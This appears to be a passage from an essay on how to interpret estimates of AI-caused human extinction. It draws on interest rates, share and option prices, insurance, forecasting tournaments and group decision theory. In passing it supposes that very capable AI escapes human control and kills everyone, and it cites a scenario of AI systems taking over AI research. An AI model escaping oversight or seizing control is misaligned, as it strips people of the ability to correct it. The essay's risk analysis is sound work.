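Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made their argument in a 2023 forum post. They suggested that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The second explanation requires some reason why better-informed traders don't profit from the mistake and thereby correct it.

Such a reason exists in the case of extinction. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that a bet on early transformative AI ties up money until the money has lost its value, because by then the winner is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Investors who expect this do better to spend more, but moving a whole economy's interest rates would take tens of millions of people doing the same.

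The number of people who expect extinction matters because the interest rate reflects average belief, weighted by spending. If people responsible for 2% of spending put extinction within ten years at 50%, and everyone else put it at zero, the rate would rise by only 0.1 points, which would be too little to notice even if the minority were right. If most spending came from people who believed 50% and acted on it, the rate would be several points higher than it is. Low rates are therefore decent evidence about what most people with money believe, or at least act on, but weak evidence about whether the minority is right.

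Someone who believes AI may cause human extinction could try to profit beforehand by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them. At a real rate of 2.9%, an inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in ten years costs about $75. If other investors came to see a 10% chance of extinction within those ten years, the price would fall to about $67.50, and the seller could buy the bond back and keep roughly $7.50. But this works only if other investors change their minds early enough for the seller to spend the money. If rates instead fell by one point for an unrelated reason, the seller would lose about $8, and rates moved by nearly that much in the past year.

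Sceptics can profit from correcting an overestimate of extinction risk more easily than believers can profit from correcting an underestimate. If exaggerated fear of extinction raised the real interest rate by one percentage point, a sceptic could buy bonds and earn an extra 1% a year for as long as the world lasted.

Professional investors also have little reason to study the question. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to Chow and colleagues' post, observes that no analyst will earn a living by working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, because the only advice that could follow is for clients to withdraw their money and spend it.

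### AI companies' shares

Chow and colleagues think beliefs about AI are harder to infer from share prices than from interest rates, although share prices seem the more natural place to look. Extinction would make the shares worthless. A government might also nationalise a successful AI company and take its profits, or the decisive system might come from a firm whose shares the public can't buy.

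Growth itself has an uncertain effect. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption, and leave out the extra return that investors want for risk. The ratio of price to yearly dividend is then

1 / (r − g) = 1 / [ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g].

With impatience at 1%, γ at 2 and growth at 2%, shares cost 33 times their dividends. If expected growth doubles to 4%, the ratio falls to 20, because the higher interest rate outweighs the larger future dividends. If growth stays at 2% but there is a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the ratio falls from 33 to 25. So a fall in share prices could come from either faster expected growth or a higher risk of extinction. With γ below 1, faster growth would raise the ratio instead.

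Using shares and bonds together can help separate growth from other causes of changes in interest rates. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) splits changes in long-run real rates into changes in expected growth, uncertainty and "pure discounting". Extinction risk would fall under pure discounting, but so would ordinary impatience, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

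The high price of AI shares may even reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy these shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification.) In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, while AI companies pay out a larger share of all dividends. A risk of extinction makes the shares less appealing as insurance.

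| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that the leap causes extinction | Price-to-dividend ratio, AI shares | Same ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same prices, although one includes no risk of extinction and the other a risk of 0.2% a year. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell which row applied, even if the model were exactly right. The S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no more around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied than around random dates.

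### Options, insurance and catastrophe bonds

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays when the share falls below that price. Suppose one put guarantees a sale at $30 and another at $29, and the first costs 4 cents more. Someone who buys the first and sells the second gets a dollar if the share ends below $29 and nothing if it ends above $30. Ignoring interest, the 4 cents implies a risk-neutral probability of about 4% that the share will collapse to that level. If a dollar would be worth four times as much after such a crash, the same price is consistent with investors believing the probability is only 1%. An AI company's shares could also collapse because its products disappointed customers, which would suggest a lower risk of extinction.

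An insurance policy can specify the cause of a loss, but the insurer charges for more than the loss it expects. If a policy pays $100 million when an AI system causes a defined disaster, and the yearly chance of that disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million a year. The insurer also has running costs, say $400,000, and must hold capital in case it has to pay. If it has many policies against unrelated events, $20 million of capital might be enough for this one. If the investors who supply that capital require an extra return of 4%, that adds $800,000, and the premium comes to $2.2 million.

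An AI disaster might trigger every such policy at once, so the insurer may need $90 million of capital for each. The premium then rises to $5 million. Dividing the premium by the payout gives 2.2% in one case and 5% in the other, though the probability is 1% in both. Insurers that can't estimate the probability tend to add a further margin.

Catastrophe bonds work similarly. Investors deposit the full $100 million in advance and receive interest plus a yearly premium, but lose their deposit if the disaster happens. This removes the danger that the insurer goes bankrupt, though investors still want compensation for the risk, especially if the same disaster would damage their other investments.

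Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay, show how analysts turn premiums into probabilities. Chow and colleagues use the formula

probability of default = 1 − exp[−S × T / (1 − R)],

where S is the yearly premium as a share of the debt, T is the number of years and R is the share of the debt that lenders recover. With a premium of 0.4%, five years and a recovery of 60%, the result is 4.9%. This is again a risk-neutral probability, with the seller's compensation for risk still inside it. Andrews and Farboodi looked at five-year swaps on US government debt and found no strong pattern around model releases. That counts against a sudden change in fears of an American default, but these swaps cover default from any cause.

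Chen's paper calls financial approaches to AI disaster "strikingly under-discussed". More insurance would provide better evidence about moderate disasters, but policies cap their payouts, so one that pays at most $100 million costs the same whether the worst case is a billion dollars of damage or the death of everyone.

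## Does a record on checkable questions support the catastrophe figures?

Since nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true, the only result anyone can ever record is survival.

Humanity's survival would be weak evidence about which forecast was best. Suppose an observer places 20% of their trust in each of the five people in the row, and humanity then reaches 2100. The penalty in the table is −100 × ln(probability given to what happened), so a perfect forecast gets zero.

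| Credence in extinction | Penalty if humanity survives | Observer's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 23% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 23% |
| 10% | 10.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 69.3 | 11% |

The observer now trusts the person at 50% about half as much as the others, but still can't choose between the people at 0.01% and 1%. Any reason to believe one of them over another has to come from their answers to other questions. Relying on those answers assumes that skill on short-term questions with known answers carries over to long-term questions about things that have never happened.

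### The first scores from the XPT

The XPT allows a partial check because the same people answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first scores in September 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The other 134 questions are still open.

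Both groups underestimated AI. The next table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
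| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

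If the experts' better record on AI carries over to extinction, their higher estimate deserves more weight. On the olympiad result, they gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 79% of the weight. Averaging the groups' medians for extinction through AI by 2100 (3% and 0.38%) with those weights gives 2.4%, up from 1.7% with equal weights. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but rapid progress in language models lay behind all four, so they are not four separate tests.

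Even the 2.4% depends on the assumption that people who are right about mathematics benchmarks are also right about extinction. Besides forecasting progress, they have to judge whether very capable AI would escape human control and whether it would then kill everyone. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. If someone held that view and shared the sceptics' 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe, becoming certain about the progress would raise their estimate only to about 0.13%. It could rise further if the progress also came sooner, since that would leave more years for something to go wrong.

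The institute also looked for a direct link between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against both the claim that good forecasters aren't worried and the claim that the worried people foresaw AI's progress.

The test is weak, though, because a person's score on 38 questions, many of them related, depends a lot on luck. If lasting skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

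Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The participants' median forecasts were more accurate than individuals' forecasts and may have beaten the first rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and predicting no change works well on those. The same rule would always put the risk of human extinction at 0%, and it would be correct every time until extinction occurred. A good score on such questions may therefore reflect a habit of predicting no change, which doesn't help in judging an unprecedented risk.

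More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts from a very different group. Most of the 421 participants came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Half expected that, by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

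| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
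| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The group predicted benchmark results fairly well, with errors in both directions. It was less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and predicting three times as much public concern as there was. The forecasts of these effects seem more relevant to judging the catastrophe figures, because a catastrophe would also be an effect of AI on the world.

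The questions closest to catastrophe were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The forecasters underestimated a dangerous ability, but several more things would have to happen between a company raising its own model's rating and anyone dying.

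People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI does not report whether the most worried participants did better than the least worried.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI, too. *AI 2027*, by the research group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted, and that OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

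### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now nearly match professional forecasters on short questions. Metaculus runs a regular tournament in which forecasting programs ("bots") and ten professionals ("Pros") answer the same questions. When a yes-or-no question resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 against the Pros, the score they would get for giving 50% to an event that happened when the Pros gave it 61%. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 for the summer, equivalent to 50% against 50.13%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten.

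ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and mostly worked alone, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts.

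Some of the AI systems may also be copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than those prices, and none demonstrably beat them.

The Metaculus result is harder to dismiss, because the Pros and the bots forecast the same questions in the same season, and the bots could not see the Pros' answers. Good Judgment cites the Pros' "large margin" in these tournaments as evidence in favor of human forecasters. The Pros had such a margin until mid-2025, but not in 2026.

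All of this evidence comes from questions about the near future. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical examples, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. If a program matches the Pros on such questions, that is no reason to trust its forecasts about 2100 more than theirs.

Parity also doesn't mean that either side is good in absolute terms. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasters can only be measured against one another, since a high success rate may just mean that the questions were easy. The superforecasters are a strong comparison group, but they gave the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

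Agreement between AI and human forecasters on extinction is also not independent confirmation, because language models are trained on human writing, including many published estimates of p(doom).

### Twenty-five years ahead

Few forecasts that look decades ahead have usable scores. The Open Philanthropy review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results. Researchers can score old predictions instead, but Open Philanthropy found many of them too vague to mark right or wrong.

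*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses precise questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which borders would change.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well people distinguished cases that happened from cases that did not. The table shows how often a forecaster, given one case of each kind, would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing would score 50%.

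| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 98% | 97% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 93% | 89% |
| Border changes, both groups | About 86% | About 75% |

Some people can evidently forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. Specialists gave North Korea a 72% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, while non-specialists gave it 52%. But specialists on border disputes did no better than non-specialists. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when events follow regular causes. Countries that build nuclear weapons need similar equipment and have similar motives, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. There have been no AI catastrophes from which anyone could have learned the causes.

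Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's questions were fairly easy, the period was calm, and only 15 of the 47 sets of answers on nuclear weapons came from specialists.

The answer scale matters even more for AI. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to round any probability below 5% down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zero. On this scale, the row of five would have become 0, 0, 0, 10% and 50%. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and much of the disagreement about AI is over differences like that.

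In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which was the event in the study most like an unprecedented catastrophe.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. That record doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for 2097, because those forecasts are nearly the same.

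The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73 (lower is better). The specialists may have understood the risk better, or the world may have been lucky. A forecaster who badly underestimates the probability of a catastrophe looks slightly better than everyone else each year until it happens, and this will also be true of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

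The forecasts of war also followed people's general views. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected more wars, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the ten-year forecast to 0.77 for the hundred-year one. The longer the range, the more a person's forecast seems to have expressed their theory of deterrence.

### Should governments ignore the figures?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not rely on these estimates. They argue there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

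One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. People have suggested extinct animals and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. There have been too few to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

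Another approach is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on elections would be no reason to believe their forecast of an alien landing, and that extinction caused by AI is about as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that a record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% confident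 that the first forecaster would have the better logarithmic score. At the Metaculus tournament's pace of about 300 questions a season, that would take over 100,000 years.

They conclude that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable", which is too strong. Their calculation has the two people answering different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. Now suppose also that every question concerns an event with a true probability between zero and the floor e, which is 1% here. The more accurate person then gains about e/4 per question on average (in natural logarithms), and the variance of that gain is also about e/4. The number of questions needed is roughly

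1.64² / (e/4) ≈ 1,100.

Large exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and that figure is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Researchers could run such a test, and it would be especially easy with AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of questions. But passing it would only show skill at forecasting rare events in general. It would not answer the stronger of the two objections, that AI extinction is unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

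Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages people to report the top of their range, because the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event occurs. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about half the higher number and 50 times the lower one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the correct probability given those beliefs.

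Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting experts over AI experts if they had to trust either. They wrote before the XPT scores came out. In those scores, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the AI experts were more accurate on questions about AI benchmarks.

They conclude that a government owes people reasons it can explain when it restricts their freedom, and they do not think a forecaster's hunch qualifies. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record.

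In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would "increase x-risk", as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. A decision to do nothing also depends on a guess about the risk. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule breaks even if the chance without it is 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

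Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither 3% nor 0.38% has the kind of support an insurer's rate has, and an official who presents either as a measurement misleads the public. Englander is right that this does not make a low number the default. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others. That is a respectable political principle, and it is strongest when the restrictions are burdensome and hard to reverse. But a rule about who has to justify themselves gives no information about how large the risk is. It also has little bearing on measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for safety research.

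Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, makes a different case for numbers. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who has been right about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for probabilities on questions that will resolve. A stated probability of extinction still lets others see what someone believes and challenge it, but no later result will show that a person who said 0.1% should have said 1%.

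## What can a decision maker do with these figures?

A government may have to act long before anyone knows which of the five people in the row is right. Suppose it can buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe, and the safeguard costs 5 on a scale where the harm of the catastrophe is 100. The safeguard is then worth buying if the chance of a catastrophe is above 5%.

### One safeguard, different verdicts

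| How the government settles the disagreement | Figure it uses | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or the median | 1% | No, by three to two |
| Log pool | 1.0% | No |
| Highest average expected gain, or the linear pool | 12.2% | Yes |
| Guarding against the worst credible belief | 50% | Yes |

When an odd number of people vote on whether a risk is above a threshold, their median estimate always agrees with the majority. If the middle estimate is below the threshold, so are all the lower ones, and together they make up a majority.

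A vote doesn't count how much each person expects to gain or lose from the safeguard. The three who vote no expect a total loss of 13.9 from it, while the two who vote yes expect a total gain of 50. The linear pool includes these amounts, but without the person at 50%, the mean would be 2.8% and the answer would be no. The linear pool also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes 10% and wants the safeguard could raise the mean by 18 percentage points by answering 100%, but would gain nothing by exaggerating in a vote.

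*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes rules for people who can't settle on one probability. The most cautious, "maximin", judges each option by its worst expected result. The Hurwicz rule uses a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. With the five beliefs, a weight of 10% on the worst expected result is just enough to justify the safeguard, since 10% of 50% is already 5%.

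To apply either rule, somebody must decide which beliefs are credible. If Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% counts as credible, a government using maximin would approve a safeguard that cost almost as much as the catastrophe. The government must also consider the worst credible belief about the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that some restrictions on AI could increase existential risk. If one credible person put the chance of catastrophe with the safeguard at 60%, the government would reject it.

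In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the other group put it at 0.12%. If everyone held their group's figure, a vote on whether the risk exceeds a 5% threshold would be tied at eleven each. A decision maker who instead averaged the two figures, weighting each by its chance of being right, would buy the safeguard if they gave the concerned view at least a 25% chance.

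### The same belief, different choices

So far the government has cared only about expected harm. Now suppose a survivable disaster would cost someone 80% of what they own. Full protection costs 4% of what they own, which is still 5% of the loss.

| Relative risk aversion | Lowest credence at which protection is worth buying |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 5% |
| 1 (log utility) | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.35% |

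Two people who both give the disaster a 1% probability will choose differently if one has log utility and the other has a risk aversion of 3. A decision to buy protection also doesn't show, by itself, how likely a person thinks the disaster is, because a risk-neutral person who believes 10% and a very cautious person who believes 0.5% may both buy it.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion, acting for humanity, might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction could not be reduced to zero. But if well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer, the planner might accept the same risk for the sake of enormous wealth. So a person's support for building AI is poor evidence that they think the risk is low.

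### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People can also want the same thing because they disagree about both the facts and the goal. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected value from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and he prefers to fight.

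Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. By this principle, society should endorse the duel, although the two men agree to it only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives society no reason to act. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, others because they expect it to leave that way of life intact.

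Such agreements could easily arise in AI policy. Two ministers might both support a licence for large AI systems, one to slow the industry down and the other because they expect it to protect the leading companies and let them move faster. People can even agree spuriously on how to settle a dispute. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Similarly, worried and unworried researchers might agree to follow the next survey's median because each group expects it to support their view.

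A natural way for a group to decide is to average its members' beliefs, average their values and choose the option with the highest expected value. In the duel, this gives each man a 50% chance of winning and makes either man's victory worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the group rejects the duel even though both men want it.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the first man's values have weight a and the second's have weight 1 − a, the group values a win by the first man at 6a − 5 and a win by the second at 1 − 6a. Both are negative when a is between one-sixth and five-sixths, so the group refuses to fight no matter who it thinks will win. It can agree with its members only if one man's values get more than five-sixths of the weight.

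Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that a group can meet four conditions together only if one person's beliefs are always the group's beliefs. The group's beliefs must depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. If all the members hold the same belief, the group must hold it too. The group must also never choose an option when every member prefers another.

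Such conflicts can arise from less extreme disagreements than the one in the duel. Suppose one person puts rapid AI progress by 2030 at 10% and another puts it at 25%. Now consider the event "rapid progress or red", where red is the result of a wheel that stops on red 40% of the time. The first person gives this event a 46% chance and the second gives it 55%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. Suppose they also support different charities, and a bet will pay one charity if the event happens and the other if it doesn't. Both people will prefer the version that pays the second person's charity if the event happens, because each thinks that version is more likely to pay their own charity. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, one can construct bets like this for any two people whose beliefs differ at all and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite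 ways.

### Which agreements should count?

According to Mongin, most theorists respond by giving up the Pareto principle rather than the group's consistency. In a 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues keep part of the principle by requiring society to follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. The group's beliefs and values must then both be linear averages of its members'. With equal weights, the row of five becomes 12.2% and the government buys the safeguard, but the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

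Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that such a group mishandles new evidence, as the linear pool did when the five people learned of an alarming incident. Dietrich's version of the duel shows how this can change a decision. The first man fears death, the second doesn't, and the second may have a better weapon. With linear averaging, the group's expected value of a duel is initially −0.75. Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. The expected value rises to +0.08 if the group updates its own earlier beliefs, but only to −0.19 if it averages the men's new beliefs, so the group should want the duel in the first case but not in the second.

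Dietrich proves that a group avoids this conflict only if it averages values linearly and beliefs geometrically. For the row of five, geometric averaging gives the log pool's 1.0%, which means no safeguard. However, the proof needs at least three possible states of the world. If the only question is whether a catastrophe happens, there are just two states, and Dietrich's conditions also allow the linear pool's 12.2%.

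Unanimous beliefs can also mislead. Suppose, in an example adapted from Mongin, that 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and someone asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Both say 10%, so linear and log pooling also give 10%. But only a person who drew a white ball would say 10%, so both must have drawn one, and the right answer is 100%. Pivato and Tchouante make a similar objection to the 2004 rule, which can follow an agreement that would disappear if people shared what they knew.

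*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more modest test. An agreement passes if there is some single belief under which all the parties would want it. In the paper's example, an inventor gives a start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. The investor puts in $1 million for half of a $10 million profit, which is worthwhile at any probability above one in six. The deal passes because both would still want it if they shared the investor's 30% estimate. The duel fails because each man would need a better than five-in-six chance of winning, and no single belief can give both men those odds.

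The test can be applied without knowing anyone's actual credence, which is useful because survey answers on AI risk are unreliable. The people at 10% and 50% pass when they support the safeguard, since both would still support it if they both put the probability at 20%. The two ministers fail, because no shared expectation about the licence could satisfy both. Passing shows only that the agreement doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs, and the shared belief that would justify it could still be false.

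Pivato and Tchouante suggest treating the group's beliefs as a question of evidence, its values as one of ethics, and its caution as one of prudence. This seems the most sensible reply for AI risk, because a theorem about fairness between people can't show how likely a catastrophe is. Their result on beliefs is deliberately weak. When everyone agrees which of two outcomes is better, the group's probability only has to lie within the range of its members' probabilities. For the row of five, this allows any probability from 0.01% to 50%.

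### Using a range

If no single number is defensible, a decision maker could keep a range. The strictest rule is to make a change only if it would be justified at every probability in the range. Under that rule, a range from 0.01% to 50% does not settle the decision when the threshold is 5%.

A narrower range may settle the decision. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) proposes a set that contains only weighted averages of individual beliefs, so that society is no more uncertain than its members' disagreement requires. Suppose the government doesn't know the right weights, but is sure that each of the five people deserves at least 10%. The averages run from 6.1% to 31.1%, and all of them favour the safeguard. If the minimum weight is only 5%, they run from 3.1% to 40.6%, and no longer all favour the safeguard. The government can therefore sometimes decide without agreeing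 on a single probability, as long as it agrees on the minimum weight each person should receive.

Individuals can also have a range of estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. A range made from everyone's best guesses would leave out the experts' own uncertainty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) presents a rule that accounts for it by requiring society to use every combination of the beliefs that its members find plausible.

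Ranges don't always remove the conflict between consistency and unanimity. Suppose one person considers anything from 0.5% to 3% possible, and another anything from 2% to 15%. If each regards every figure in their range as equally plausible, society can respect both by using figures between 2% and 3%. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this doesn't work if people find some figures more plausible than others and disagree about which is most plausible. If the first person finds 1% most plausible and the second 8%, society must again ignore one of them if it follows every unanimous preference.

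Disagreement can also be a reason to look for more evidence before deciding. If the government trusts the five people equally, buying the safeguard now gains 7.2 on average. If it could first find out who was right, it would buy only if the person at 10% or the person at 50% was right, and gain 10 on average. The information would be worth 2.8, more than half the price of the safeguard. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method called "conditional trees" for generating useful forecasting questions about AI risk. But the adversarial collaboration found that even the best questions that resolve by 2030 would close only a small part of the gap.

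### How much would the action change the risk?

Real safeguards rarely remove a risk completely. If a safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, it is worth its cost when

(p₀ − p₁) × harm > cost.

The safeguard that costs 5 must therefore reduce the risk by more than five percentage points. If it halves the risk, the original risk must be above 10%, as the mean of 12.2% still is. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, the original risk must be above 20%.

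People may also disagree about how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, so the most worried person isn't necessarily its strongest supporter. The person at 50% might think the safeguard is nearly useless and would lower the risk only to 49%. The person at 1% might think it would work perfectly and lower the risk to zero. Both expect a reduction of one percentage point and should pay the same amount, while someone who expects it to cut the risk from 10% to 2% should pay eight times as much.

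A published estimate may also account for protective measures that the forecaster expects. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe gives the example of a large asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction is close to zero only because people would act, so the low figure doesn't mean that nobody needs to. Sharpe thinks AI is harder because there is no natural baseline without safety work, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Forecasters can still estimate the risk with and without one particular measure, and leave everything else to develop as they expect. This doesn't require a baseline without any safety work, so Sharpe goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

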